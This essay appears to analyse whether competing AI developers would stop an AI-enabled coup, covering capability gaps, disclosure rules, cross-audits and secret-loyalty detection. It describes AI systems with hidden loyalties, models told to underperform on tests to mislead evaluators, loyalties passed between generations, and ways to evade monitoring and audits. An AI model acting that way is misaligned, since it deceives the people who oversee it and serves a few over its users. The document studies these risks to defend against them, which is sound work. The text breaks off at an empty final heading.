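# Would rival AI developers block an AI-enabled coup?

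## What is the counterweight objection, and how much does the report concede to it?

A coup is an illegal seizure of power over a state, usually by people who already hold part of that power. Scholars often distinguish military coups from executive coups. In a military coup, officers use troops, or the threat of troops, to remove the government abruptly. In an executive coup, a head of government who took office lawfully removes the checks on their own power, usually gradually, by appointing loyalists to the courts, filling the legislature with supporters, and passing laws that move authority to the executive. Venezuela was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but it gradually went through all of these steps, and by 2020 most observers regarded it as authoritarian.

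In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argued that advanced AI would make both kinds of coup easier, even in established democracies, and would make possible a third kind, led by the heads of an AI company. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the large strategic questions raised by very capable AI, published the report in April 2025. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power, by a small group or one person, that advanced AI makes possible. The report considers AI much more capable than any that existed when it was published. Such AI outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers.

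History is little guide to company-led coups. The nearest precedents involve rich American firms in poor countries, such as the fruit company that arranged a coup in a "banana republic". In an August 2025 interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said he knew of no arms manufacturer that had tried to take over the state it supplied, and gave two reasons. Weapons need soldiers to operate them, and soldiers have their own commitment to the law. A state also buys from several manufacturers, all of which would have to collude. He expects AI to weaken both protections, since autonomous weapons need no soldiers and just one to three companies may have the most powerful AI.

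### The three risk factors

An AI system with *singular loyalty* openly obeys one person or a small group above law and institutions. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse, stall or leak, but a workforce of such systems removes the need for human helpers. Davidson and colleagues worry most about military use. A head of state can argue that robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and an army in a hurry may deploy them without a clear rule for illegal orders.

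A *secret loyalty* is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. Leaders of AI projects are the most likely to plant one. A chief executive could have the company's internal AI systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would build it into the generation after that. An army could eventually buy a system that had inherited the loyalty.

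*Exclusive access* means that a few people have sole use of AI capabilities that would help them seize power. It can arise when one frontier project (a company or government programme building the most capable AI of its time) pulls far ahead of the others, or when executives or officials inside a project keep the best systems for themselves. Even if the army does not yet run on AI, the people with access could use it to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a political campaign against the courts. Exclusive access also contributes to the other two factors. For example, a chief executive with much better AI than anyone else's could plant a secret loyalty that outsiders lack the skill to find.

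### The objection

The counterweight objection is the claim that rivals with similar AI would stop any one group from seizing power. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, made the more general point to Davidson that whenever somebody warns that powerful AI will let people do a bad thing, it is natural to ask why other people would not use powerful AI to stop them.

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI risk, has made a related argument about AI agents rather than human plotters. Barnett disputes the idea that one AI, or a unified set of them, will violently take over the world. Wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among businesses all roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few hold a great deal but one holder rarely has more than 80%. If competing AIs have comparable power, takeover by one of them should initially seem improbable. Barnett adds that even an agent strong enough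 to win might do better by trading within the law, because war wastes resources and the attacker may lose.

Only part of this argument applies to human plotters. The point about having much to lose does apply, because the head of a successful AI company is already rich and free and would lose both wealth and freedom if a coup failed. The point about shares of power applies less well, because a coup does not require most of a country's power. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson and colleagues cite both cases to show that a small force can be enough when others don't intervene.

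The objection has stronger support in how coups succeed. Davidson relies on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* explains military coups as contests over expectations. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and to avoid a bloodbath, so the plotters' main task is to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. This is why plotters seize the radio station and confidently announce victory, which seems true if nobody contradicts them. A rival developer with good AI might trace the plot and publish the true balance of forces, or keep its own systems running in defence of the government. It could cast doubt on the plotters' victory without having to outgun them.

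Rivals might also deter a coup without acting. Davidson and colleagues think that many potential plotters are opportunists, who would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear chance. Anyone who expected several well-equipped competitors to resist would see no such chance. Those competitors have strong reasons to resist, since a dictator with an AI workforce could take their companies or positions.

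### Four conditions

For rivals to stop a coup already under way, four things have to be true.

1. **Rivals keep up.** Some other developer or government has AI close enough in strength to matter. The gap between one project's best AI and its rivals' is its capability lead, which can be counted in months or in amount of progress.
2. **Rivals notice in time.** They learn of the attempt while it is still possible to defeat it.
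3. **Rivals have the means to act.** Good AI and good information are not sufficient without something to act through, such as legal authority, computing power, or control over troops and machines.
4. **Rivals choose to act.** They accept the cost and the danger, and do not wait for someone else or make a deal with the plotter.

All four conditions must hold for one rival, or for several who work together. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it. A single rival would then stop the coup about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A second rival with the same odds raises the chance that at least one succeeds to about 65%, but only if the two fail independently. Often they would not, because an auditor may well miss a secret loyalty that another auditor missed, and a law that restricts one company also restricts its competitors.

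Filan suggested two answers to his own question, and Davidson agreed with them on AXRP. With exclusive access, other people do not stop the plotter because their AI is not as good, so the first condition fails. With singular loyalty, the leader's control over the machines is at least arguably legal, so at some point anyone who resisted would be the one staging the coup. This affects both the means and the will to act, even if everyone has equally good AI and can see exactly what is happening. Secret loyalty, which Filan did not mention at that point, undermines the second condition.

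How well rivals could act as a counterweight also depends on whether they are domestic or foreign. Domestic rivals include competing AI companies and, if they have capable AI of their own, the legislature, the courts, opposition parties and parts of the armed forces. They are close to events, and the companies may supply the same army, but they are under the plotter's jurisdiction if the plotter runs the government. Foreign governments are outside that jurisdiction and have their own forces, but they see less of what is happening, and intervening may mean war. In a discussion on AXRP of countries that are already autocratic, Davidson mentioned intervention by another state as something one could imagine, but said he was not excited about pushing for it.

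In a footnote, Davidson and colleagues give foreign powers a more modest role. If coup leaders control only one state, outsiders could prevent them from locking in their rule indefinitely, although treaties of non-interference might become permanent. This would help with the aftermath of a coup but would not prevent one. They also think that very rapid AI progress could give one country extreme dominance over all others, in which case no foreign government would be strong enough to act as a counterweight to a coup there.

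### What the report concedes

Davidson and colleagues do not devote a section to this objection. They respond to it in parts of the introduction (section 1), the discussion of risk factors (section 3), the mitigations (section 5) and the notes. Taking these responses together, they concede more than the tone of the summary suggests.

The report makes its plainest concession in section 3.3, where it accepts that if everyone had access to the capabilities that help in seizing power, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. But it disputes the objection's premise that access will be widespread. It expects access to become concentrated, both between projects and within them.

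The introduction also concedes that the risk is "significantly higher" with a sole frontier project. It remains serious with several similarly capable companies, because their executives or senior government officials could still use their positions to seize power. A note explains that a single project is worse because nobody outside it would have the expertise to audit its systems, and the state would depend on one supplier for all its AI. A second project of similar strength eases both problems, so this reasoning implies that rivals offer real protection.

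Their recommendations rest on the same idea. They want governments to buy military AI from multiple providers and to avoid merging AI development into one national project unless other risks require it. Davidson went further on AXRP, saying that two separate labs would secure a lot of the benefit. The labs could cross-audit, with one developer's AI or staff examining the other's AI for hidden aims. An army could let one company's system control a robot and give another's the power to shut it down. He also accepted that a company planning a coup would want to spread its AI faster than its competitors, because success would be much less clear if half the military were under another company's AI.

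*AI-enabled power grabs*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly recommends distributing powerful AI among multiple stakeholders as a check on any one of them, but warns that wide distribution has its own dangers. The profile draws largely on the work of Davidson and colleagues, so it should not count as an independent opinion.

These concessions are narrower than they may look, because "everyone" is a much stronger condition than "three companies". In a multipolar world, several independent frontier projects or states have comparable AI capability, but a handful of executives could still control each project's best systems. The legislature, the courts and the public would then have nothing comparable, and the counterweight would be a few people at competing firms. Having several companies may even help plotters in government. Davidson remarked on AXRP that a few separate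 companies could be in quite a weak position to bargain with a government that demanded AI without guardrails.

Filan asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States. Davidson said 10%, though he called the figure "very made up", and he gave about the same probability for a takeover by AI systems themselves. He thought some of the steps were fairly likely: a very small number of companies develop superintelligent AI, the government could gain a lot of control over its use if it tried, and company leaders want at least somewhat more power than they have. He was more doubtful that a key executive would do something as egregious as planting a secret loyalty before the world had put checks in place, and that the plan would then work technically. Two such steps at 40% each give 16%, which he considered in the rough range of 10%. As he explained this, he began to think the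 answer should perhaps be higher, since a company and a head of state offer separate routes whose probabilities might be added. Two independent routes at 10% each would give a combined probability of 19%.

Rivals affect this estimate only indirectly, through the number of companies Davidson expects and the checks that might be in place by then. He gave no odds that a competitor would stop an attempt, so the 10% doesn't show how much protection he thinks rivals provide. Someone who thinks they provide more could accept the rest of his reasoning and arrive at a lower figure.

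## Would rivals keep up with the leading developer?

In the autumn of 2026 the best AI models from different companies were close in strength, at least among those released to the public. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines nine benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. When it launched the current version on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. A day later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed both with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported that Google's slightly better Gemini 4 Neon, released three weeks after Carbon, scored 61 but came third because OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the meantime.

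Even a company that had fallen well behind could recover. On 3 September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's flagship model was months late, its best available model ranked tenth on the index, and Meta's chief AI officer was mocking the company in public. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) showed Google level with GPT-6 Astra, and four weeks after that Google was first. But Google is an unusual laggard because it has its own chips and a very profitable business to pay for them, and a smaller company in the same position might not have caught up.

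The leading developer seems to be weeks ahead. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's newest model 65 points, four more than Neon. Google's best score on the same index rose by 11 points between the models it released on 30 September and 18 November, and at that pace a four-point gain would take two or three weeks. This conversion is crude because index points are not units of time. Part of the gap also reflects spending, since Fable 5.2 cost about $27 per task in these tests and Neon about $6.

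Who leads also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on the old version of the Artificial Analysis index, but Argon trailed by seven points on the new version. Neither version focuses on the abilities that would matter most in a coup, such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

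A larger problem is that public rankings omit models that companies use only internally. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had not released it by the following April. An executive planning a coup would use the internal model, and the gap between it and rivals' internal models could be larger or smaller than the public gap.

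### Why the number of frontier projects might shrink

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues observed that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Nineteen months later, the same three companies held the top places on the Artificial Analysis index. The number of leading companies has not fallen, but Davidson and colleagues expect it to, for three reasons.

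One is cost. They cite estimates that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and that data centres could cost hundreds of billions. Frontier AI also has many features of a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. Developing a model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little.

The leading developer could also pull ahead through a feedback loop. Once AI can automate AI research, better AI speeds up further improvements, and the first project to reach this point might quickly leave its rivals too far behind to block a coup.

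Governments could also end the competition deliberately. As AI becomes more powerful, a government might merge its country's AI companies into a single project with no domestic rivals, to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states or to pool the companies' chips. A US congressional commission has already called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

In note 43 of the report, Davidson and colleagues list four trends that point the other way:

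- **More entrants.** Among the models with the highest training costs, the research group Epoch AI counted four separate developers between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty since.
- **Cheap catch-up.** The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came close to the best models of its time with relatively little computing power.
- **Theft.** As models become more valuable, more people will try to steal their weights, the numbers that a developer needs to run a trained model.
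- **Rising profits.** More companies may build AI as it pays better.

They judge these trends weaker overall but do not explain why. For cheap catch-up, at least, the reason is that the leader keeps advancing while costs fall. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, so a model that takes a billion dollars' worth of computing today would take about a ninth of that in two years. Davidson and colleagues think that less wealthy groups can often replicate frontier capabilities one to two years late. This is fast enough to spread dangerous abilities widely, but it may be far too slow to stop a coup.

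The figures for late 2026 are consistent with this. In October the best model with openly available weights, or weights its developer planned to release, was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trailed the leader by 12 points. The gap had been 3 points on the previous version of the index, but the new version relies more on private tests. The wider gap therefore doesn't show that open models had lost ground, since they may have looked better on the old tests partly because developers could prepare for them. Rankings also vary by task. When Gemini 4 Carbon was first overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on a benchmark of office work.

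Someone who steals a model gets a single copy that goes out of date, and they still need chips to run it. Rising profits seem to be the most important of the four trends because they can fund a second and third developer at the frontier.

### What a three-month lead could become

The feedback argument is the strongest reason to doubt the first condition, because feedback could turn a small lead into a large one within months. Davidson and colleagues estimate a 40% chance that, in the first four months after a project fully automates its AI research, better software alone brings as much progress as three years did at recent rates. Progress in those months would average nine times the recent pace.

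A rival might be three months behind when the leader automates its research, and still depend on human researchers. Each month, the leader then makes nine months of progress at the old pace and the rival makes one, so the gap widens by eight. After three months, the gap is 3 + (3 × 8) = 27 months of progress. By then the rival has reached the level at which the leader automated its research, and can automate its own.

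For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the leader's speed is steady and that the rival gets no help from AI until it has fully automated. The table shows the gap under other assumptions, in months of progress at the old pace.

| What happens after the leader automates | Gap after 3 months | Gap after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| The leader stays at nine times the old pace. The rival automates after 3 months and matches that pace. | 27 | 27 |
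| The leader stays at nine times the old pace. The rival automates after 1 month and matches that pace. | 11 | 11 |
| The leader slows to three times the old pace after month 4. The rival follows the same path 3 months later. | 27 | 9 |
| The leader stays at nine times the old pace. The rival never automates. | 27 | 59 |

If a rival follows the leader's path three months later, then once both have automated research, it trails by three times the leader's average speed over the last three months, as in the first and third rows. The gap grows when progress accelerates and shrinks when progress slows, even though the rival stays three months behind. If the rival automates two months sooner, as in the second row, its deficit falls by more than half. In practice, a rival this close would probably have automated part of its research already, which would also shrink the gap.

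By the report's estimate, there is a 40% chance of this much progress and a 60% chance of less, so slower progress is more likely.

The report cited the analysis behind this estimate as forthcoming, and Davidson later published it as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. It gives about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. These figures are compatible with the 40% estimate, which covers a shorter period.

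The model begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It holds computing power constant and simulates a loop in which better software does more research, which in turn produces better software. The result depends on the initial speed-up, the distance to the limits of what software can achieve, and *r*, which is roughly how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Davidson's median for *r* is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and he gives only about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate at first. In the other 40% of cases, a rival that follows the same path would start to close the gap soon after automating its own research.

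In a discussion of this work on the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that the model looked far more rigorous than its inputs justified. Some inputs were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and the reader saw no argument for the assumed limits of software. Davidson agreed that the limits were especially speculative and that the range should be wider. After another reader found an addition error in the upper limit, Davidson reran the model with a much higher one. The chance of more than three years of progress hardly changed, while the chance of more than ten years rose by about 10 percentage points. The dispute about limits therefore matters little for a gap of 27 months, though it does matter for the most extreme scenarios.

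An objection about data is more damaging to the estimate. The model counts data as part of software, but much recent progress came from training on text that already existed on the internet, and automated researchers cannot find another comparable supply. Davidson called the treatment of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses, though he thought AI might write training material that taught useful skills more directly. The model's assumption of constant computing power errs in the opposite direction. He estimated that continued growth in computing power would make the slower, later part of the explosion two to three times as fast.

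None of this gives a reliable number, but the conclusion doesn't depend on one. If automation speeds up research several times over, a gap of a few months could grow to a year or more, and whether rivals keep up will depend largely on how soon they automate too.

### How a leader could extend the lead, and what it could do with it

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways for a leader to prolong a temporary advantage. One is to buy more chips, perhaps including chips its own AI had designed. Extra chips speed up research and make existing models more capable, since a model often does better with more computing power for each question. The score of OpenAI's o1 model on a mathematics exam, for example, rose from about 20% to about 80% this way.

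The leading developer could also lobby for restrictions on its competitors, with national security as a plausible excuse, particularly during a war. It might sabotage them by using AI to hack their training runs or to make their models secretly loyal to the leading developer. Davidson and colleagues admit that such attacks would be risky, but think they are more likely if the government supports them or if the AI is good enough to leave no trace.

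A company with a large lead could try to build up military force in private. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 one AI project could control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. Most of that range is well above the roughly 20 million people who now work full time in research and development worldwide. The company could direct much of this AI workforce to designing autonomous weapons without employing anyone who might warn the public. A small force might be enough to seize power, as it was in Dahomey and Ghana.

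Weapons also need factories, materials and tests, which are harder to speed up than software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will accelerate research less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. This gives rivals some time to catch up. If a private arsenal takes a year to build, a competitor three months behind could automate its own research well before the arsenal is ready. Hacking robots that the army already uses would be faster, leaving rivals less time.

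A company might also outgrow the state without a coup. If it kept a monopoly on the best AI, earned trillions of dollars and grew faster than the rest of the economy, it could eventually own most of the country's resources, possibly without breaking a law. Davidson and colleagues mention this route but don't analyze it or say how plausible they find it. Competitors would be especially useful here because the route depends on years of monopoly profits, which ordinary competition would reduce even if no competitor intended to resist anyone.

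### Could governments keep rivals level on purpose?

The simplest measure is to avoid merging the companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether the West should centralise its development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It concludes that centralisation is probably harmful overall because it concentrates power, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

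A single project would escape expert audits and have no commercial reason to sell its best systems to outsiders, whereas competing companies must keep improving their products or lose customers. It would probably also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. A well-designed project could reproduce some benefits of competition, for instance by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But these arrangements would be policy choices that the project's leaders could reverse once they had enough power.

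The main drawback of keeping several projects is racing. A company that fears losing its place has less time for safety work, and each additional project gives someone another chance to build an AI that escapes human control. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against centralisation, accepts that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate. Racing could also make coups more likely, since precautions against them take time and investment. A close contest would help meet the first condition, but it would also make companies and armies more likely to deploy AI without proper checks.

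Merging the Western companies would not necessarily end the race. Pooling their chips might widen the United States' lead over China, giving it more time to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. A merged project might also be slower and less inventive. The effect on theft is unclear, because a single project would be easier to guard but also a more valuable target. Forethought adds that regulation could restrain racing among Western companies, and that competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine each other's systems and want to look responsible.

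The risk of a coup is a strong reason not to have a single project. But someone who thinks that racing is very likely to end in a takeover by AI itself could reasonably accept a higher risk of a coup in return for a slower, more careful project.

A firm policy of preserving several AI companies would not keep them equally capable. Three independent companies provide little protection if one automates its research three months before the others and then speeds up ninefold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Both measures would help lagging companies more than a ban on mergers would, because they directly address computing power and access. But a responsible developer has most reason to withhold the most dangerous capabilities, and a rival might need those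 capabilities to keep up.

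## Would rivals notice a coup being prepared?

Developers who keep pace with the leader can resist a plot only if they know about it. A plotter inside an AI company needs to hide both how capable the company's internal AI is and whom it really serves. A head of state has less need for secrecy because, as Davidson pointed out on AXRP, a president can openly seek control of the army's AI.

### Hidden capabilities

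Companies use their models internally for months before releasing them. When Davidson and colleagues published their report in April 2025, no rule required companies to tell the public what those models could do, though several had voluntarily committed to share some of this. Davidson and colleagues feared that once AI had automated research, a few people could develop one model after another without involving anyone else. If a model was secretly loyal to those people, they could also tell it to do badly on tests so that outsiders would underestimate it.

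AI developers now face more disclosure rules, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones. California and New York require documents such as safety frameworks and transparency reports, and developers that signed the European Union's code of practice have promised safety reports to the EU's AI Office. But these rules mostly don't require companies to reveal how much of their research is now done by AI. Companies publish such figures when they choose to, each using its own measures, and their model reports cover only individual models at public release.

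Outside inspection has not filled the gap. The most extensive independent assessment so far is the evaluator METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Pistillo and colleagues, redactions removed most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety work was dropped midway through the study. Checks on computing use also matter for detecting a coup, because a secret project to train loyal systems or design weapons would use a lot of computing power.

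Davidson and colleagues want developers to share information about capabilities and computing power with their own employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies. Their list doesn't mention rival developers, who would have to rely on published information and on people willing to tell them what they know.

Filan suggested to Davidson that AI companies can't keep very big secrets because their employees often move to competitors. Davidson thought that much of the protection against a secret coup came simply from employing humans, who have ties to the rest of society. A company that told its staff about a coup and asked them to keep quiet would soon regret it.

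This protection weakens as AI takes over the work. AI led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. "Led" means that AI did most of a task from a general request while people supervised. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people read about 50. People still set the direction of research and make the major decisions about releases, so a plot in 2026 would probably need several of them to cooperate or to miss what was happening, though that may soon change.

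*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more hopeful about monitoring. A plotter would probably use AI systems as researchers to create the secret loyalty, and would have to instruct them in something close to ordinary language. Defenders could then concentrate on checking what humans write to the AI, which is much easier than checking everything it does. But someone independent has to read those messages, and Davidson and colleagues think a chief executive could demand unmonitored access, for example by arguing that it saves time or reduces legal risk. Competitors also don't normally see a company's internal logs.

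Governments can demand more access than competitors can, but they too could miss signs of a coup. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of interest* reports that in the United States, every institution able to test frontier models belongs to the executive branch, and that their results are classified. Those institutions have good reason to check whether a model is loyal to a company or a foreign power, but no such reason to check whether it is loyal to the executive branch itself.

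### One loyalty, many suppliers

Plotters would also have to hide the AI's loyalty to them. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into models with openly available weights, and that audits limited to questioning the model from outside miss them. They also mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behavior was discovered, but a more careful plotter might leave fewer traces.

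Davidson and colleagues expect the first generation of loyal AI to be the hardest to create, because other AI systems or human staff might notice and object. Later generations inherit the loyalty more easily. Even thorough testing by an army before it buys an AI system may therefore come too late, because the company's internal systems could already have put a great deal of effort into making sure the product passes.

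A military that buys from several contractors as a precaution may still depend on one AI developer. If one project's AI is much better than the rest, every contractor may have to design its products with that AI to compete. The AI could then pass its loyalty on to all of those products or leave the same security flaw in each. Davidson and colleagues therefore want military systems designed with AI from several independent projects, which is a stricter requirement than using several contractors.

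The same thing can happen with advice. In one of their scenarios, an army has several AI advisers, but most personnel use the best one. A group of officers hacks it and has it tell all its users at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The people best placed to contradict the plotters would be getting their information from a system the plotters controlled.

This problem is more serious when one developer has a large capability lead. When the best models are as close in capability as they were in the autumn of 2026, contractors have little reason to all choose the same one. The Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier developers in 2025, each worth up to $200 million, so the American military at least has alternatives.

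### What a second developer adds

Davidson proposed that two similarly capable developers check each other's AI, in audits and in the field. This works only if the two AIs don't share a secret loyalty. He argued that if the companies train their AI separately, a secret loyalty in one company's AI is not strong evidence that the other's has the same loyalty and would collude.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a secret loyalty exists only where someone has planted it, and that one person is unlikely to get inside every leading company. A government that suspected one supplier could give the same problem to Claude, Gemini and GPT and look for discrepancies. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, could affect every company at once, because the technical problem may be equally hard for all of them. The post gives two exceptions: one actor might compromise all the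 companies, or one company might pull so far ahead that no peer could check it. It considers the second more likely than not.

Loyalties at different companies are probably independent, but auditors may still make the same mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the systems they watch. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore advises governments to buy from several vendors and to obtain their evaluation tools independently of the systems being evaluated.

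Auditors do have one advantage in that they can guess whom the AI might serve. The LessWrong post counts about 25 high-priority candidates, mostly company leaders and senior officials of major powers, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 with all technical insiders included. An auditor can test for loyalty to each of them, whereas no comparable list exists of the ways an AI might go wrong by accident.

Davidson also doubts whether a company could turn a secret loyalty into control of an army. Because a general-purpose model would not control the weapons directly, it would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems, running on hundreds of kinds of equipment, and make sure they would all still obey the plotters. Contractors might have humans or weaker AI review the designs. The military already worries about foreign spies inside AI companies and would be looking for this kind of tampering. He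 said that the task might turn out to be impossible, and that a plotter would find it hard to know in advance whether it was.

Filan suggested that a plotter might also hesitate because a company that can build an AI with a hidden loyalty should worry that the AI is deceiving the company too. Davidson was mostly unconvinced, since a company willing to deploy the AI anyway would already have accepted most of that risk. But he agreed that a company worried about misalignment might not want to rush its AI into the military, as a coup would require.

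A rival whose AI controls half the military would make a coup harder, but how much harder depends on what that half would do. In the interview, Davidson said that 10% of the forces could be enough for a coup if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. A rival's systems therefore offer little protection if they stand aside, however many there are. Giving one company's AI the power to switch off the other's is better, because it can work even when the plotters have more weapons.

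### What audits have found

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. According to Davidson and colleagues, the teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. The experiment was about objectives that emerge by accident, but Davidson and colleagues think the method applies even more directly to secret loyalties.

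Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

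The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, a second AI that generated many varied prompts. Tools that examined the model's internals did less well than the best questioning tools. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. With the best tool, the auditor found the behaviour more than 80% of the time in the easier group of models, but the tool lost most of its advantage in the hardest group.

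These numbers could be too high or too low for real audits. The auditor, Haiku, knew there was something to find, had ten guesses, and was newer and generally stronger than the Llama 3.3 models it examined. But Haiku is Anthropic's smallest type of model, and it could not see the training data, which had made a large difference in the earlier experiment. Since every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, the results also don't show how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. This matters because a rival's accusation will carry little weight if people expect false alarms.

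More worryingly, Pistillo and colleagues mention that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish companies' production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned, including one called Hacker-Opus.

Rival developers have audited each other at least once, in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 schemed, made false statements, resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, and followed developers' instructions when users tried to override them. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but saw some concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse.

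The exercise showed that competitors can cooperate on testing. Both relaxed some safeguards for the tests, and OpenAI found it useful that Anthropic tried unusual scenarios outside its own priorities. But the exercise was far from an audit for secret loyalties. OpenAI did not test for them, and both companies examined only models that were already public. OpenAI also worked through a public interface, which gave it roughly the same access as the unsuccessful team in the experiment by Marks and colleagues.

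Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see much more, including the model's internals, its training data and preferably the code and its history. A company would be especially reluctant to show these to a competitor. It might instead let auditors question an AI system that can read the confidential material but can't leak it.

### A developer with better AI than its auditors

None of these experiments set an auditor against a developer with much better AI. Davidson thinks such an advantage would make a large difference. He described a company whose loyal AI could pass outside auditors' tests because those tests were much less sophisticated than the company's own.

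A clean audit by a weaker rival would then be weak evidence that an AI has no secret loyalty. Suppose an army thinks there is a 10% chance that a supplier's AI has one, and that auditors never raise false alarms. If an audit would catch 58% of secret loyalties, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5% (0.1 × 0.42 ÷ (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9)). If the supplier's lead reduces the detection rate to 5%, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9.5%. Nobody outside the supplier could tell which detection rate was correct, because measuring it would require examples of loyalties hidden with the supplier's better AI.

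A plotter who avoids detection at first could still be discovered later. Davidson gave the example of a company that trains a loyal model undetected, but five years later someone invents a better test and tries it on a stored copy. To prevent this, the company would have to lock away the weights, deal with the training data records and keep curious employees from running their own tests. Davidson thought that for most of a period of rapid AI progress, a company considering such a plot might conclude that it would probably get caught.

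This gives rivals a second chance to detect the plot even if they are behind. A developer that trails by three months will soon have AI as good as the AI that hid the original loyalty. The leader's newest systems may still be too advanced for it to audit, but the loyalty in the older ones doesn't get any harder to find. If someone outside the company has kept a copy of an older system, the rival could find the loyalty in it and warn everyone who uses systems descended from it. The plotter would have to act before then, and getting loyal systems into an army could easily take longer than three months.

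## Could rivals who noticed stop it, and would they?

A rival may have AI as good as the plotter's and see exactly what is happening, but still have no way to use that AI to stop the coup. Filan suggested on AXRP that people willing to break the law could stop a president by replacing the AI systems loyal to the president with their own. Davidson was doubtful. The government controls the army's robots and decides what software they run, so outsiders can't install anything on them. Outsiders would face the same difficulty with an automated government office. Their AI could analyse the office's decisions and recommend better ones, but it would lack the legal power to carry them out.

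So in an executive coup, the plotter's advantage may be authority rather than more capable AI. In a scenario Davidson described, the president insists during a tense period with China that the AI being rushed into American forces must follow the commander-in-chief, and overrides critics who point out that this would allow a coup. The plan is obvious, so it doesn't require unusually clever AI. Once the robots are in service, the president ignores one check on presidential power after another, sends the robots to clear away protesters, and fires or jails officials who refuse to go along. Davidson expects the president to use no more force than necessary, because looking legitimate helps.

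It is unclear whether the law forbids such an army. Davidson thinks the US Constitution is plainly meant to limit the president's control of the military, but its framers did not foresee robot soldiers, and he isn't confident the wording rules them out. Filan adds that American courts, especially the Supreme Court, tend to give more weight to a law's text than to the intention behind it, which could favour the president.

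The president's authority over the machines matters most where automation is complete. Davidson accepted that staff who use AI could switch to another system, and human soldiers can refuse orders. So rivals have the most power before the machines are deployed, while people are still arguing over whom the machines should obey. At that stage there is no visible sign of a coup, and the argument may look like an ordinary contract dispute.

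### What happened when a supplier refused

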